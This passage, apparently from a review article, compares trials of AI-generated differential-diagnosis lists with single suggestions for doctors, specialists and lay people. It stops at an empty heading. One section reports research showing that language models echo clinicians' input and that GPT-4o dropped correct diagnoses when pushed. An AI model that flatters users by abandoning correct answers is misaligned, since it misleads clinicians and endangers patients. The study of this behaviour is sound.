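Being able to name the condition did little to help people decide what to do next. People with the dermatologists' list chose an appropriate next step, such as a home remedy or an urgent appointment, in about 63% of cases, compared with 60% for those using web search. The AI's list did not significantly improve these choices, and people who used it were slightly more likely than the web searchers to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would have (30% against 27%). The cards described each condition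 in general terms, regardless of how severe the case in the photograph was.

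## Trials in general medicine that compare a list with no list

General practitioners and hospital physicians work from a patient's history, examination and test results, whereas radiologists and dermatologists mostly judge images. Researchers have tested lists in general medicine for decades, first with programs such as QMR and Isabel and now with language models. Nearly all of these studies compared a list with no list, so any gain could come entirely from the first diagnosis listed. How likely that is depends on whether the list was ranked and whether clinicians had to commit to one diagnosis.

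### AMIE and search engines on published cases

*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, by Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google, reports a trial of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model with extra medical training. Twenty American internists worked through 302 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles. Two internists with similar experience read each case and listed possible diagnoses without help. Both then revised their lists using search engines and reference works, and one of them, chosen at random, could also use AMIE.

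AMIE's screen showed a suggested opening question asking for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them. The internists asked roughly three questions per case and used other tools in fewer than 5% of tasks. Specialists who had the full case reports then rated the lists without knowing who or what had produced them.

| Source of the list | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis anywhere (top-10 accuracy) | Average length |
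|---|---|---|---|
| Internists unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% | 6.4 |
| Internists with search | 24.3% | 44.4% | 6.9 |
| Internists with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.7% | 7.6 |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% | 10 |

The article also gives the unaided top-10 accuracy as 36.1%, which appears to cover only the search group. That group gained the correct diagnosis in 37 cases, lost it in 12 and ended with 134 correct lists, so it must have started with 109 (36.1%). The AMIE group gained it in 73 cases, lost it in 11 and ended with 156 correct lists, so it must have started with 94 (31.1%). The two starting figures average 33.6%. AMIE's users began five points behind the search users and finished seven points ahead (P = 0.03), so the final comparison probably understates how much AMIE helped.

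That advantage almost disappears when only the first diagnosis counts. AMIE's users put the correct diagnosis first in about three more cases out of 302 than the search users did. In the 56 cases that the researchers classed as having no overlap with AMIE's training text, the search users did so more often, at 29.2% against 24.6%. AMIE's advantage over search came from correct diagnoses lower down the internists' lists. AMIE's own list had the correct diagnosis below first place in about 30% of cases, twice the share in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, so it gave the internists many chances to change their leading diagnosis.

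A single suggestion might have done as well as the list. An internist who always copied AMIE's first diagnosis would have been right in 29.2% of cases, more often than the internists were after reading the whole list. The top-10 results don't rule this out. If the internists in the AMIE group had added only AMIE's first diagnosis to their unaided lists, their top-10 accuracy would have been between 31.1% and 60.3%. The lower figure applies if that diagnosis was right only in cases they had already solved, and the higher figure if it was right only in cases they had missed. Their actual top-10 accuracy of 51.7% falls within this range, and the article doesn't report the overlap needed to narrow it.

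Specialists also rated how appropriate each list was, from 1 to 5, compared with one they had drawn up themselves. The average was 3.74 for unaided lists, 3.80 with search and 4.06 with AMIE. AMIE's users were more likely to include every reasonable diagnosis. Revising a list took just over seven minutes with either search or AMIE.

In the 42 neurology cases, top-10 accuracy was 51.2% with AMIE and 36.6% with search. In the 33 paediatric cases, it was slightly lower with AMIE (30.3% against 33.3%). These groups are small, but a participant's remark in the study's 2023 preprint suggests why an internist might gain more from a list in an unfamiliar specialty. The participant found search adequate when they already had a good idea of the differential, but got little from typing "infectious causes of headache". AMIE could produce a list from the case alone, without a starting idea from the clinician.

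### Why the internists did not match AMIE

An internist who copied AMIE's ten diagnoses would have scored 59.1%. The internists who used AMIE fell about 22 cases short of that, although they could list ten diagnoses and wrong ones didn't lower their scores. AMIE's longer lists don't explain the gap, because AMIE still scored 59.4% when McDuff and colleagues cut each list to the length of the internist's own.

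The researchers suggest that the internists filtered out AMIE suggestions they thought wrong or irrelevant. Interviews with five of the internists pointed to three possible reasons for the shortfall: they stayed close to their first lists, their follow-up questions sometimes misdirected AMIE, and AMIE did not indicate when its answers were uncertain. The trial did not test any of these explanations. If filtering was the cause, it did not visibly improve the lists, because specialists rated AMIE's own lists more appropriate (4.34) than those of the internists who used it (4.06).

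The internists may never have seen some of the missing diagnoses. To score AMIE on its own, the researchers used its answer to one fixed prompt, but each internist had a separate conversation with it, so the list an internist saw could differ from the one the researchers scored.

The trial's main outcome was a list of diagnoses, so its results are less informative about patients who need treatment at once. The internists' leading diagnosis was wrong in about three out of four cases, whether they used AMIE or search. The cases were also far harder than most that internists see. The internists had images and laboratory tables, which AMIE lacked because it processed only text.

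### Ophthalmologists and residents who revised their lists

A later version of AMIE, built on Google's Gemini, was about as accurate as the doctors who used it. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists diagnosed 100 written cases of eye disease. Each case went to a resident, a fellow and a consultant, who each gave their top three diagnoses, read AMIE's analysis and revised their answers if they wished.

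| | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 83.0% | 92.0% |
| Ophthalmologists before AMIE | 83.7% | 91.3% |
| Ophthalmologists after AMIE | 87.3% | 95.3% |

The last row averages the results for the three grades of doctor. Unlike the internists, the ophthalmologists ended up more accurate than the model. This can happen when doctors and a model make different mistakes and the doctors can tell which is right. The ophthalmologists were better placed to judge this because the cases covered conditions that a general ophthalmologist should recognize.

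The three doctors agreed on the leading diagnosis in 77 of 100 cases, up from 66. Their first diagnoses also became more accurate, with 11 more correct out of 300. Agreement alone would be a poor sign of quality, because doctors who copy the same error also agree. If each extra correct answer came from a doctor who had disagreed with two correct colleagues, the same 11 changes would account for both increases.

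The benefit varied by grade. Fellows improved from 78% to 86% and consultants from 83% to 87%, while residents fell from 90% to 89%. Sevgi and colleagues suggest that residents see a wide range of eye disease, whereas their seniors often practise in a narrower field and gain more from advice on cases outside it. Each grade had only three doctors, so individual differences could also explain the pattern.

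As in other before-and-after experiments without a comparison group, some of the improvement may come from the doctors' second look at the case. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a list from that of a single suggestion, because AMIE's analysis included both a differential, with arguments for and against each condition, and a statement of the most likely diagnosis. Several doctors found the lists too inclusive and wanted a more focused answer that explained the leading diagnosis. A single suggestion would give them that focus, but it would leave out the unlikely but dangerous conditions that they also wanted to stand out, such as an aneurysm in a patient with a painful palsy of the third cranial nerve.

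In a similar experiment, resident physicians revised their lists for 35 recent case records from Massachusetts General Hospital after seeing a ranked list from OpenAI's model o1. Their revised lists were slightly longer and included the correct diagnosis more often, but the typical position of the correct diagnosis hardly changed. Similarly, the internists' advantage over search lay in the lower items. The caution about a second look applies to the residents too. Models that received the combined lists of several physicians put the correct diagnosis first more often, whereas a single physician's list sometimes helped and sometimes did harm.

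### Lists before and after the doctor has an opinion

All of these doctors wrote down their own diagnoses before they saw the AI's. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, some of the 297 general practitioners saw a list at the start instead. The practitioners diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or shortness of breath. In each case a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms, as irritable bowel syndrome might in a woman with ovarian cancer. Only one final diagnosis counted for each patient.

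Doctors without a list were right in 63% of cases, and those with an early list were right in 69%, an odds ratio of 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). Doctors who saw a list after giving a diagnosis were right in 65%, an odds ratio of 1.10 compared with no list (0.88 to 1.37). The trial supports an early list over no list more strongly than it supports an early list over a late one, because the two intervals overlap widely and the article compares each group only with the doctors who had no list.

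Unlike the lists a language model would normally produce, the early list averaged 17 diagnoses, always included the correct one, and appeared in a different random order for each doctor. The researchers didn't rank it because they feared that doctors would ignore the lower items. They also kept it on the screen for at least 20 seconds. A doctor who copied the first item would have been right about once in 17 cases, so the gain can't have come from a top-ranked suggestion, though it might have in the trials of AMIE. The doctors must have used the list as a reminder of what to consider.

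Even so, this trial doesn't show that a list is better than a single suggestion. The list included the correct diagnosis in every case, but doctors still missed it in 31% of cases. Without a list they missed it in 37%, so the list prevented about one in six errors. A single suggestion that was right most of the time might well have prevented more.

#### A simulation with actors

Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, tested the early list in realistic consultations. Thirty-four London general practitioners each saw six patients, played by actors, while using their ordinary record software. On another day they saw six more, using software that displayed 16 to 22 possible diagnoses as soon as they typed the reason for the visit. The software listed common diseases first and reordered the list as the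 doctor entered symptoms.

The working diagnosis was correct in 101 of 204 consultations without the list (49.5%) and 119 of 204 with it (58.3%). Counting alternatives that the doctor had noted raised these figures to 120 and 138. The gain was 18 consultations by either measure, whereas AMIE's gain over search was mostly in the lower items on its list. Perhaps a doctor who sees a list at the start can use the rest of the consultation to decide between its items. The internists and residents had the whole case before they saw the model's list and could not gather more information.

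The session with the list always came second, so practice might explain part of the improvement. Kostopoulou and colleagues reject this explanation because accuracy did not rise significantly within either session. However, the odds of a correct diagnosis did rise by about 10% with each patient in the first session, though this could be due to chance. If the trend was real and continued, it would raise the odds by about 77% over six patients, more than the 41% that the researchers attribute to the software.

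The software also let doctors click on a diagnosis to see its typical symptoms, and doctors recorded 12 symptoms and signs per consultation instead of fewer than two. Recording more of them may have helped by itself. The researchers did not test a version that showed only one diagnosis and its typical symptoms, which would have shown how much the other 15 or more diagnoses contributed.

### Why a late list helped in one trial and not in another

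Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, found that late advice did help. They gave 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practising physicians 16 written cases, half from among the easiest in an older collection and half from among the hardest. One group used Isabel knowing only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, then read the rest of the case. The other group read the whole case first. Early use raised the share of participants' lists that contained the correct diagnosis from 12% to 19%, and late use raised it from 21% to 30%.

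The results probably differ mainly because the trials defined success differently. The Canadian trial by Sibbald and colleagues gave credit if the correct diagnosis was anywhere on the participant's list, while the British trial of 297 general practitioners scored one final diagnosis. A doctor who has settled on pneumonia might then see the correct diagnosis, pulmonary embolism, on a list shown late. Adding it in second place would count as a success in the Canadian trial, but in the British trial she would have to give up pneumonia. Sibbald and colleagues similarly note that their participants refined a differential, while the British doctors had to revise a diagnosis.

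Scoring may not be the whole explanation. Sibbald and colleagues also tried a score that accounted for the position of the correct diagnosis, and they say it led to the same conclusions. Participants in the late group could enter symptoms from the whole case into Isabel, so its lists were based on more information than in the early group. In the British trial, the researchers made the late list by removing from the early one the diseases that the doctor's questions had already ruled out.

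Every group in the Canadian trial eventually used Isabel, but the data still allow an approximate comparison between using it and not using it. When participants had just read the whole case, only the early group had used Isabel. The first two columns below compare the early and late groups at that point, and the third shows the late group after it used Isabel.

| Participants | Whole case, no Isabel yet | Whole case, Isabel used earlier | Whole case, then Isabel |
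|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Residents | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Practising physicians | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| All | 21% | 25% | 30% |

Students who saw the list early seem to have gained diagnoses that they would not have thought of later. Practising physicians gained nothing lasting from early use, presumably because they thought of the same diagnoses once they had the full case. Late use added five points for them, though some of that gain may come from revising the list once more. The article doesn't test the difference between the first two columns, and each figure is based on about 30 people.

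Late use also did better overall, at 30% against 25% for the final lists. This contradicts the prediction in the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Enhancing Clinicians’ diagnostic Hypotheses with Electronic Differential Diagnosis support*, that early use would bring the largest improvements. In the article, the researchers instead say they expected early use to lengthen lists but have little effect on accuracy, and late use to improve accuracy. The advantage of late use is therefore better treated as a finding to confirm than as a successful prediction.

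Even with late help from Isabel, 70% of the lists lacked the correct diagnosis. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) pooled earlier tests in which Isabel itself retrieved the correct diagnosis 89% of the time. Sibbald and colleagues confirmed that all the correct diagnoses were in Isabel's database, but they don't report how often Isabel displayed them. Without that figure, it is unclear whether participants overlooked the correct diagnosis or never saw it, and only an overlooked diagnosis is evidence against using a list.

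A list may also change which tests and treatments doctors choose. In an older before-and-after experiment with Isabel, *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, users added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 case episodes and dropped no clinically important ones. However, they removed important tests from their plans in 44 episodes and important treatment steps in 24. Trials that score only the list of diagnoses would not measure these changes. A single suggestion might cause the same harm, but the experiment didn't test one.

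### Open access to a chatbot

Doctors with access to a capable model may not get a useful list from it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4 as they liked. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians might have written poor prompts, stayed with their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but tested none of these explanations.

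Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring rules but gave every doctor a list. Seventy doctors pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to return five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. GPT-4 then compared its diagnoses with the doctor's in a table that noted agreements, disagreements and the evidence for each. One group saw GPT-4's analysis before answering and scored 85%. The other group answered first without AI, scoring 75%, and scored 82% after seeing the analysis.

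The researchers credit the design of the program, since the model was no better than the one Goh and colleagues had used. Of the 43 doctors who answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis, 14 asked it nothing further, yet all 14 changed their answers after reading the analysis. This supports the researchers' explanation, because these doctors got useful advice without needing to be skilled at prompting.

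The two trials' results differ less than they appear to. Doctors who saw GPT-4's analysis first gained 9.9 points (interval 4.7 to 15), and those who answered first gained 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6). Both intervals overlap with the one from Goh and colleagues. The trials also used different graders, and only 8% of the doctors in the later trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one. The gain for doctors who answered first also includes the effect of reconsidering each case.

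Of the 19 points for each case, 15 were for naming plausible diagnoses and the findings for and against them, two were for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps, so these scores are not the share of patients whom doctors diagnosed correctly. This scoring favours a list almost by definition, because a single suggestion supplies at most one of the three diagnoses that doctors had to name. The four points for the final diagnosis and next steps are closer to what matters for a patient. On these, the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis improved in 52 cases after seeing it, did worse in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

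Everett and colleagues also found that GPT-4's list depended on what the doctor had typed, even though they had told the model to ignore the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared on GPT-4's list in about half of the cases where it had received them first, but in only one of the 29 where it had not. A language model's late list may therefore repeat the doctor's own ideas, which makes it a less useful check on them. Older programs, such as the one that produced the British trial's late list from fixed rules, did not have this weakness.

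### Lists in everyday practice

In experiments, researchers put the list in front of doctors, who might not otherwise consult it. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* cites a trial in which junior doctors in a paediatric outpatient service had access to Isabel but looked at its advice only about 2% of the time. In the Canadian trial, late use of Isabel put the correct diagnosis on the doctor's own list in nine more cases out of 100. If doctors consulted it for only 2% of patients, about one patient in 550 would benefit. The real figure could be better, since doctors presumably look for help with harder cases, though they don't always know when they need it.

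Time is one obstacle. Participants in the Canadian trial spent about a minute and a half on Isabel when they used it early and just over three minutes when they used it late. The London general practitioners had ten-minute appointments but took nearly 14 minutes on average even without the new software. Consultations lasted about 40 seconds longer with the software, a difference that may be due to chance, and the actors were equally satisfied with and without it. The list also appeared automatically, so doctors did not have to decide that they wanted help.

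A list can improve care only if the doctor acts on it. Sibbald and colleagues warn that doctors may not investigate a diagnosis they have added because tests are scarce, they worry about liability, or their colleagues would not order the tests. The vignette trials can't measure whether doctors act on a list, because each case ends when the doctor submits it. Sibbald and colleagues also cite a study of children entering intensive care, in which diagnostic accuracy was 4% higher when clinicians used Isabel.

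Evidence on language models in clinics is newer and provides even less information about format. Sevgi and colleagues cite a large study of primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with a language model's support than without it. To find out whether its staff should see five diagnoses or one, a clinic would need to assign both versions at random and follow the patients until their diagnoses are certain.

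## Whether clinicians notice a correct diagnosis lower on the list

The main advantage of a list depends on clinicians finding the correct diagnosis when it isn't first. In a trial by Friedman (1999), 216 faculty physicians, residents and medical students diagnosed cases alone and then with QMR or a similar program, ILIAD. The participants' own lists contained the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before using the program and 45.4% afterwards. As in the Canadian trial of Isabel, researchers could tell how many clinicians overlooked the diagnosis only by recording what the program displayed.

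### How a listed diagnosis gets lost

On the invented list, pulmonary embolism comes third, after pneumonia and viral pleurisy. A doctor may stop at pneumonia and never read the third line, read it and judge an embolism unlikely, or add embolism to her own differential but keep pneumonia as her leading diagnosis. A shorter list might help a doctor who stops reading early, while one who wrongly dismisses the embolism needs evidence for it. A doctor who ranks it below pneumonia may need no help, provided she orders a scan for it.

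Older programs often listed the correct diagnosis below first place, where clinicians could miss it. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* cites two studies in which the correct diagnosis came first in only 23% and 28% of cases. In other tests, it was among the first ten in 44% to 78% of cases. Four reported average ranks for the correct diagnosis were 2.3, 9, 10 and 10.7, so clinicians often had to read far down the list to find it.

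Sometimes clinicians don't read any of the list. According to *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, doctors tried to open a diagnostic aid on 595 occasions but examined its advice on only 177 (30%), so the order of the items can't have mattered on the other 418. Usage logs of this kind don't record how far down the list a doctor read. In the 104 cases that the researchers assessed in detail, the advice led the doctor to consider the diagnosis eventually established at discharge only three times, yet the share of workups that the researchers considered unsafe fell from 45.2% to 32.7%. The aid seems to have helped mainly by prompting doctors to consider other important conditions or tests.

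### Saved screens from QMR

*Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses* (Berner, Maisiak and colleagues, 2003) came closer to recording what clinicians saw. Seventy internal medicine residents received two to four hours of training with QMR and two months of access to it. Each resident worked through four difficult written cases, all rare or atypical. For each case, they wrote a differential, used QMR however they liked, saved the last screen they viewed, and revised their differential, which could contain up to 20 diagnoses. Eight screens went unsaved, leaving 272 case readings.

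When used as well as possible, QMR listed the correct diagnosis among its first 20 suggestions in every case. But the residents chose which findings to enter, so the correct diagnosis could appear at different ranks for different residents, or not at all. The researchers grouped ranks in fives and called the first ten prominent.

Residents mostly kept diagnoses close to their original ones. Whether they changed them was related to whether the correct diagnosis was among QMR's first ten. This suggests that a diagnosis's position on the list matters, but the residents' own skill may explain some of the relationship. A resident who recognizes the most informative findings and enters them will get a better list, and will also be more likely to accept the correct diagnosis when it appears. To measure the effect of rank alone, researchers would have to randomly vary where the same diagnosis appears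 on the list.

Because ranks are grouped in bands of five, the results also don't distinguish a diagnosis in first place from one in fifth, the difference that matters most when comparing a list with a single suggestion. A final differential counted as correct if it included the diagnosis anywhere, so the results don't show how many residents made it their leading diagnosis.

An earlier study of QMR, *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs, 1999), tested 108 physicians, mostly internists and family doctors. The physicians were more likely to select the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it, even if irrelevant suggestions accompanied it. The researchers inferred that the program reminded physicians of diagnoses they would otherwise have missed. But every physician used QMR, and the cases in which it displayed the correct diagnosis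 may also have been easier for doctors.

### A randomized trial with ten-item lists

A Japanese trial shows that a comparison without a control group can be misleading. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 physicians 16 vignettes of real patients admitted to hospital within a day of an outpatient visit. An AI system had written the histories from information the patients entered. Half the physicians also saw the system's ten most likely diagnoses. All the physicians had two minutes per vignette and could write down three diagnoses, any of which could earn credit.

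The researchers chose the vignettes so that the AI's list contained the correct diagnosis in exactly half of them.

| Vignettes | Correct answers with the list | Correct answers without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the AI's list | 74 of 88 (84.1%) | 65 of 88 (73.9%) |
| Correct diagnosis not on the AI's list | 27 of 88 (30.7%) | 34 of 88 (38.6%) |
| All | 101 of 176 (57.4%) | 99 of 176 (56.3%) |

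(The article prints 64 instead of 65 in one place, but its totals require 65.)

Even without seeing the AI's list, physicians did 35 percentage points better on the vignettes the AI had solved than on those it had not. The same cases were evidently easier for both the AI and the physicians. If every physician had seen the list, as in the 1999 study with QMR, the whole difference might have been attributed to the list.

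The list had a small effect. Physicians who had it gave nine more correct answers than those without it when it contained the correct diagnosis, and seven fewer when it didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the overall gain was 1.1 points (95% confidence interval −9.8 to 12.1). This gain also depends on the researchers' decision to omit the correct diagnosis from half the lists. If 80% of the lists had included it and physicians had responded the same way, they would have scored about 73% with the list and 67% without it.

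#### Correct items that physicians left out

When the AI's list contained the correct diagnosis, physicians still left it out in 14 of 88 answers (15.9%), which Harada and colleagues counted as omission errors. Most of the other answers would have been right without the list, so the low omission rate is weak evidence that physicians read it well. The control group, which had no list, missed the same diagnoses 23 times. The list therefore seems to have prevented nine of 23 misses, or about 39%, which is the better estimate of how often it supplied a diagnosis that physicians lacked. With so few physicians, the true share could be much higher or lower.

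Neither the 84% nor the 39% can be used as the share of correct lower items in the earlier break-even calculation. The physicians had three answers rather than one, and the articles don't say where the correct diagnoses appeared on the AI's list, so some may have been first.

A second article on the trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), covers all 975 diagnoses that the physicians wrote. With the list, 70.2% matched one of the AI's ten items, compared with 55.1% without it. This 15-point difference (interval 8.9 to 21.4) is the list's minimum effect, since a physician might also have replaced one listed diagnosis with another. Seeing the list reduced the share of diagnoses that were not on it by about a third, from 45% in the control group to 30%.

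Matches rose more further down the physicians' own lists, by 10 points for their leading diagnosis, 18 for their second and 19 for their third. Physicians seem to have used the AI partly to fill places where they had no strong opinion. This fits the dermatology experiments by Groh and colleagues, in which a suggestion entered doctors' lists far more often than it reached the top. Because the lists had only three places, each new diagnosis usually replaced another. This helps when the new diagnosis is correct, but it can also remove a correct one that the physician had thought of.

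Harada and colleagues wanted to know why omission errors happen. Physicians might be reluctant to take anything from the list, or they might take several items but not the correct one. In the vignettes where the list contained the answer, about 84% of the physicians' diagnoses matched the list, which seems to favour poor selection over reluctance. But this average doesn't rule out reluctance. About 39 of the 246 diagnoses in those vignettes did not match the list, and the 14 answers that missed the correct item could have contained up to 42 diagnoses. Nearly all the unmatched diagnoses could therefore have come from physicians who ignored the list in those cases. Counting the matches within those answers would be enough to distinguish the two explanations.

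The physicians' accounts suggest that experience affects how they use the list. Most residents and fully trained physicians said they formed their own diagnoses before checking it, while most interns looked at it soon after reading the vignette. The group with the list took a median of 103 seconds per case and the control group took 90, a difference that may be due to chance. Thirteen seconds isn't long for weighing ten diagnoses, though the list may also have saved physicians time in coming up with them.

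#### Wrong items that physicians adopted

Commission errors were about as frequent as omission errors, at 26 of 176 answers (14.8%). An answer counted as a commission error only if every diagnosis in it was wrong and came from the AI's list. By a looser measure, physicians adopted wrong items far more often. In the vignettes where the list lacked the correct diagnosis, 56% of the diagnoses physicians wrote were on the list, and therefore wrong. Some of these matches would have occurred without the list, since they were only about 15 percentage points more frequent with it.

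Interns made commission errors in 25.0% of answers, residents in 12.5% and fully trained physicians in 9.4%. Only three interns had the list, so one unusually trusting intern could account for much of this trend. The rate of omission errors showed no relation to experience. Experienced physicians may be better at rejecting wrong items but no better at spotting the right one, though 14 omissions are too few to establish that.

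### Listed but not chosen

Physicians can leave out a correct diagnosis even when it is at the top of a list. In *Impact of a Computer-Based Diagnostic Decision Support Tool on the Differential Diagnoses* (2012), Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues showed 20 first-year residents three cases and then DXplain's list of 15 to 20 diseases for each. The correct diagnosis was always first because the researchers, who worked at the laboratory that developed DXplain, had chosen cases in which the program did well.

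In the hardest case, a woman with ovarian cancer had bloating, abdominal pain and frequent urination, which led residents to think of the bladder and bowel. Three residents had listed ovarian cancer before seeing DXplain's suggestions. Another 13 then added it, and four still left it out. It was on the first line of the suggestions, so those four probably read it and judged it unlikely. No resident had ranked ovarian cancer first initially. After seeing the suggestions, six did, while the other ten who included it still preferred another diagnosis.

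The other two cases, appendicitis and colon cancer, were more obvious. All 20 residents listed appendicitis after seeing DXplain's suggestions, but 15 had already thought of it. Seven residents in each case moved the correct diagnosis to first place. The list mainly led residents to take a diagnosis more seriously, and a single suggestion could presumably have done the same. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect of a lower rank.

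Kämmer and colleagues' experiment, which gave medical students an unranked checklist, also distinguishes missing the correct diagnosis from noticing it and choosing another. When the checklist included the correct diagnosis, students put it on 89% of the shorter lists they then wrote for themselves, but only 75% of their final diagnoses were correct. About 11% of the answers were wrong because the student never wrote the correct diagnosis down, and about 14% because the student wrote it down but chose another, so more than half of the errors came after the student had noticed it. Making the correct diagnosis more visible would not have helped these students much, but evidence for and against each candidate might have.

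A program's ranking may influence where clinicians rank a diagnosis as well as whether they include it. *Accuracy and usability of a diagnostic decision support system* (2021) describes a randomized trial in which medical students diagnosed three cases of rheumatic disease, with or without a program. Averaged over the cases, 69% of the students with the program included the correct diagnosis and 50% put it first. Without the program, 64% included it and 53% put it first. In the third case, the program included the correct diagnosis for 51% of students but ranked it first for only 4%. In that case, 20% of the students with the program put the correct diagnosis first, compared with 35% of those without it. These differences may be due to chance. If they are real, a low rank can lead someone to demote a diagnosis she would otherwise have put first, and an unranked list would avoid this.

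The table shows which of these losses each study can identify.

| Study | Could researchers tell whether the correct diagnosis was displayed? | Whether the clinician read it? | Whether the clinician included it? | Whether the clinician put it first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berner and colleagues (2003) | Yes, on the last screen | No | Yes | No |
| Harada and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Not reported |
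| Feldman and colleagues | Yes, always first | No, but likely | Yes | Yes |
| Kämmer and colleagues | Yes, unranked | No | Yes | Yes, as the final diagnosis |

None of the four studies can distinguish a diagnosis the clinician didn't read from one the clinician read and rejected. This makes it hard to explain why internists who used AMIE did worse than AMIE alone. In dermatology, Tschandl and colleagues found that raters who changed their minds almost always switched to the top-ranked diagnosis, but all seven labels were in view, so the data don't show whether raters overlooked the lower ones or rejected them. Eye tracking could help distinguish the two, as could a screen that asks the clinician to accept or decline each item. The website used by Groh and colleagues did this for its one suggestion. However, clinicians who must respond to every item will read more carefully than they would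 in a busy clinic.

### Clinicians who suspect the diagnosis get a better list

Berner and colleagues also found from the saved screens that residents who were already considering the correct diagnosis were more likely than the others to get QMR to display it prominently. One likely reason is that someone who suspects a disease knows which findings point to it and enters them, so the program confirms the suspicion. A resident who has missed the disease enters other findings and gets a list that misses it too.

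A program's overall accuracy makes it look more helpful than it is if the program lists the correct diagnosis more often for clinicians who already suspect it. In a hypothetical group of 100 residents, 40 suspect the correct diagnosis, and the program puts it in the top ten for 32 of them. It does so for only 18 of the 60 who don't suspect it. The program's top-10 accuracy is therefore 50% overall but 30% among the residents who need the reminder. Showing everyone the same prepared list, as the trials by Harada and Feldman did, removes this difference and may overstate what clinicians would gain from a program they operate themselves.

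A language model can process the whole case, so it doesn't depend on the clinician to select findings, but it can still copy the clinician's opinion. Everett and colleagues noticed this when GPT-4's lists repeated diagnoses that doctors had typed. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect with 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model first produced a differential from the case alone. It then received the same case with either an expert's differential that included the correct diagnosis or a misleading one that omitted it. With either list, the researchers instructed the model to carry out its own analysis.

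The models' lists contained the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when the models were given the expert's differential, and 5.4 points less often when they were given the misleading one. In all 21 configurations, the expert's input also raised the share of lists that had the correct diagnosis first, while the misleading input significantly lowered that share in 13. Because the case never changed, only the clinician's input can explain these shifts, which was not true with QMR.

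The large gain from expert input is less useful than it appears. The expert's differential already included the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve its score by copying it, and Lopez and colleagues could not tell copying from better reasoning. A clinician who has already thought of pulmonary embolism learns nothing new from finding it on the AI's list, though its rank might make her more confident. The loss from misleading input affects clinicians who haven't thought of the diagnosis, who would benefit most from the list.

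Misleading input affects some models much more than others. GPT-4o's lists contained the correct diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often after misleading input. GPT-5's rate fell from 75.5% to 65.1% without extended reasoning, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points with more reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate hardly fell. Newer models may therefore be less prone to this error, though longer reasoning did not consistently help Claude Sonnet 4.5.

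Clinicians can also persuade a model to drop a correct diagnosis. In another part of the study, the researchers gave models that had selected the correct diagnosis a plausible argument for a wrong one. GPT-4o switched to the wrong diagnosis 97.0% of the time. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 did so only 5.6% to 7.3% of the time, but when they had started with a wrong diagnosis, they accepted an argument for the correct one in only about 27% of cases. A doctor who says she doubts the third item on a list may therefore get a revised list without it, whether or not her doubt is justified.

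The researchers recommend that users of the more compliant models get the AI's differential before entering their own. Doctors can still commit to a diagnosis first, as Xu and colleagues advised, by writing it down where the model can't access it. When clinicians do share their ideas, it also helps to add that they aren't confident. With that addition, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input.

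### Lay people who consult a language model

People without medical training miss correct diagnoses both when they describe the case to a model and when they choose from its suggestions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to identify conditions that could explain one of ten medical scenarios. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search.

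Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 90.8% to 99.2% of cases. In conversations with participants, who often left out important details, the models did so in only 65.7% to 73.2%. These participants then included a relevant condition in their answers less than 34.5% of the time. People who used their own methods had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

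The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Clinicians would choose better, and they would usually see the suggestions in a list, whereas in these conversations the suggestions could be scattered over several messages. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the model gave a correct answer first and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details.

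## How clinicians overrule wrong advice

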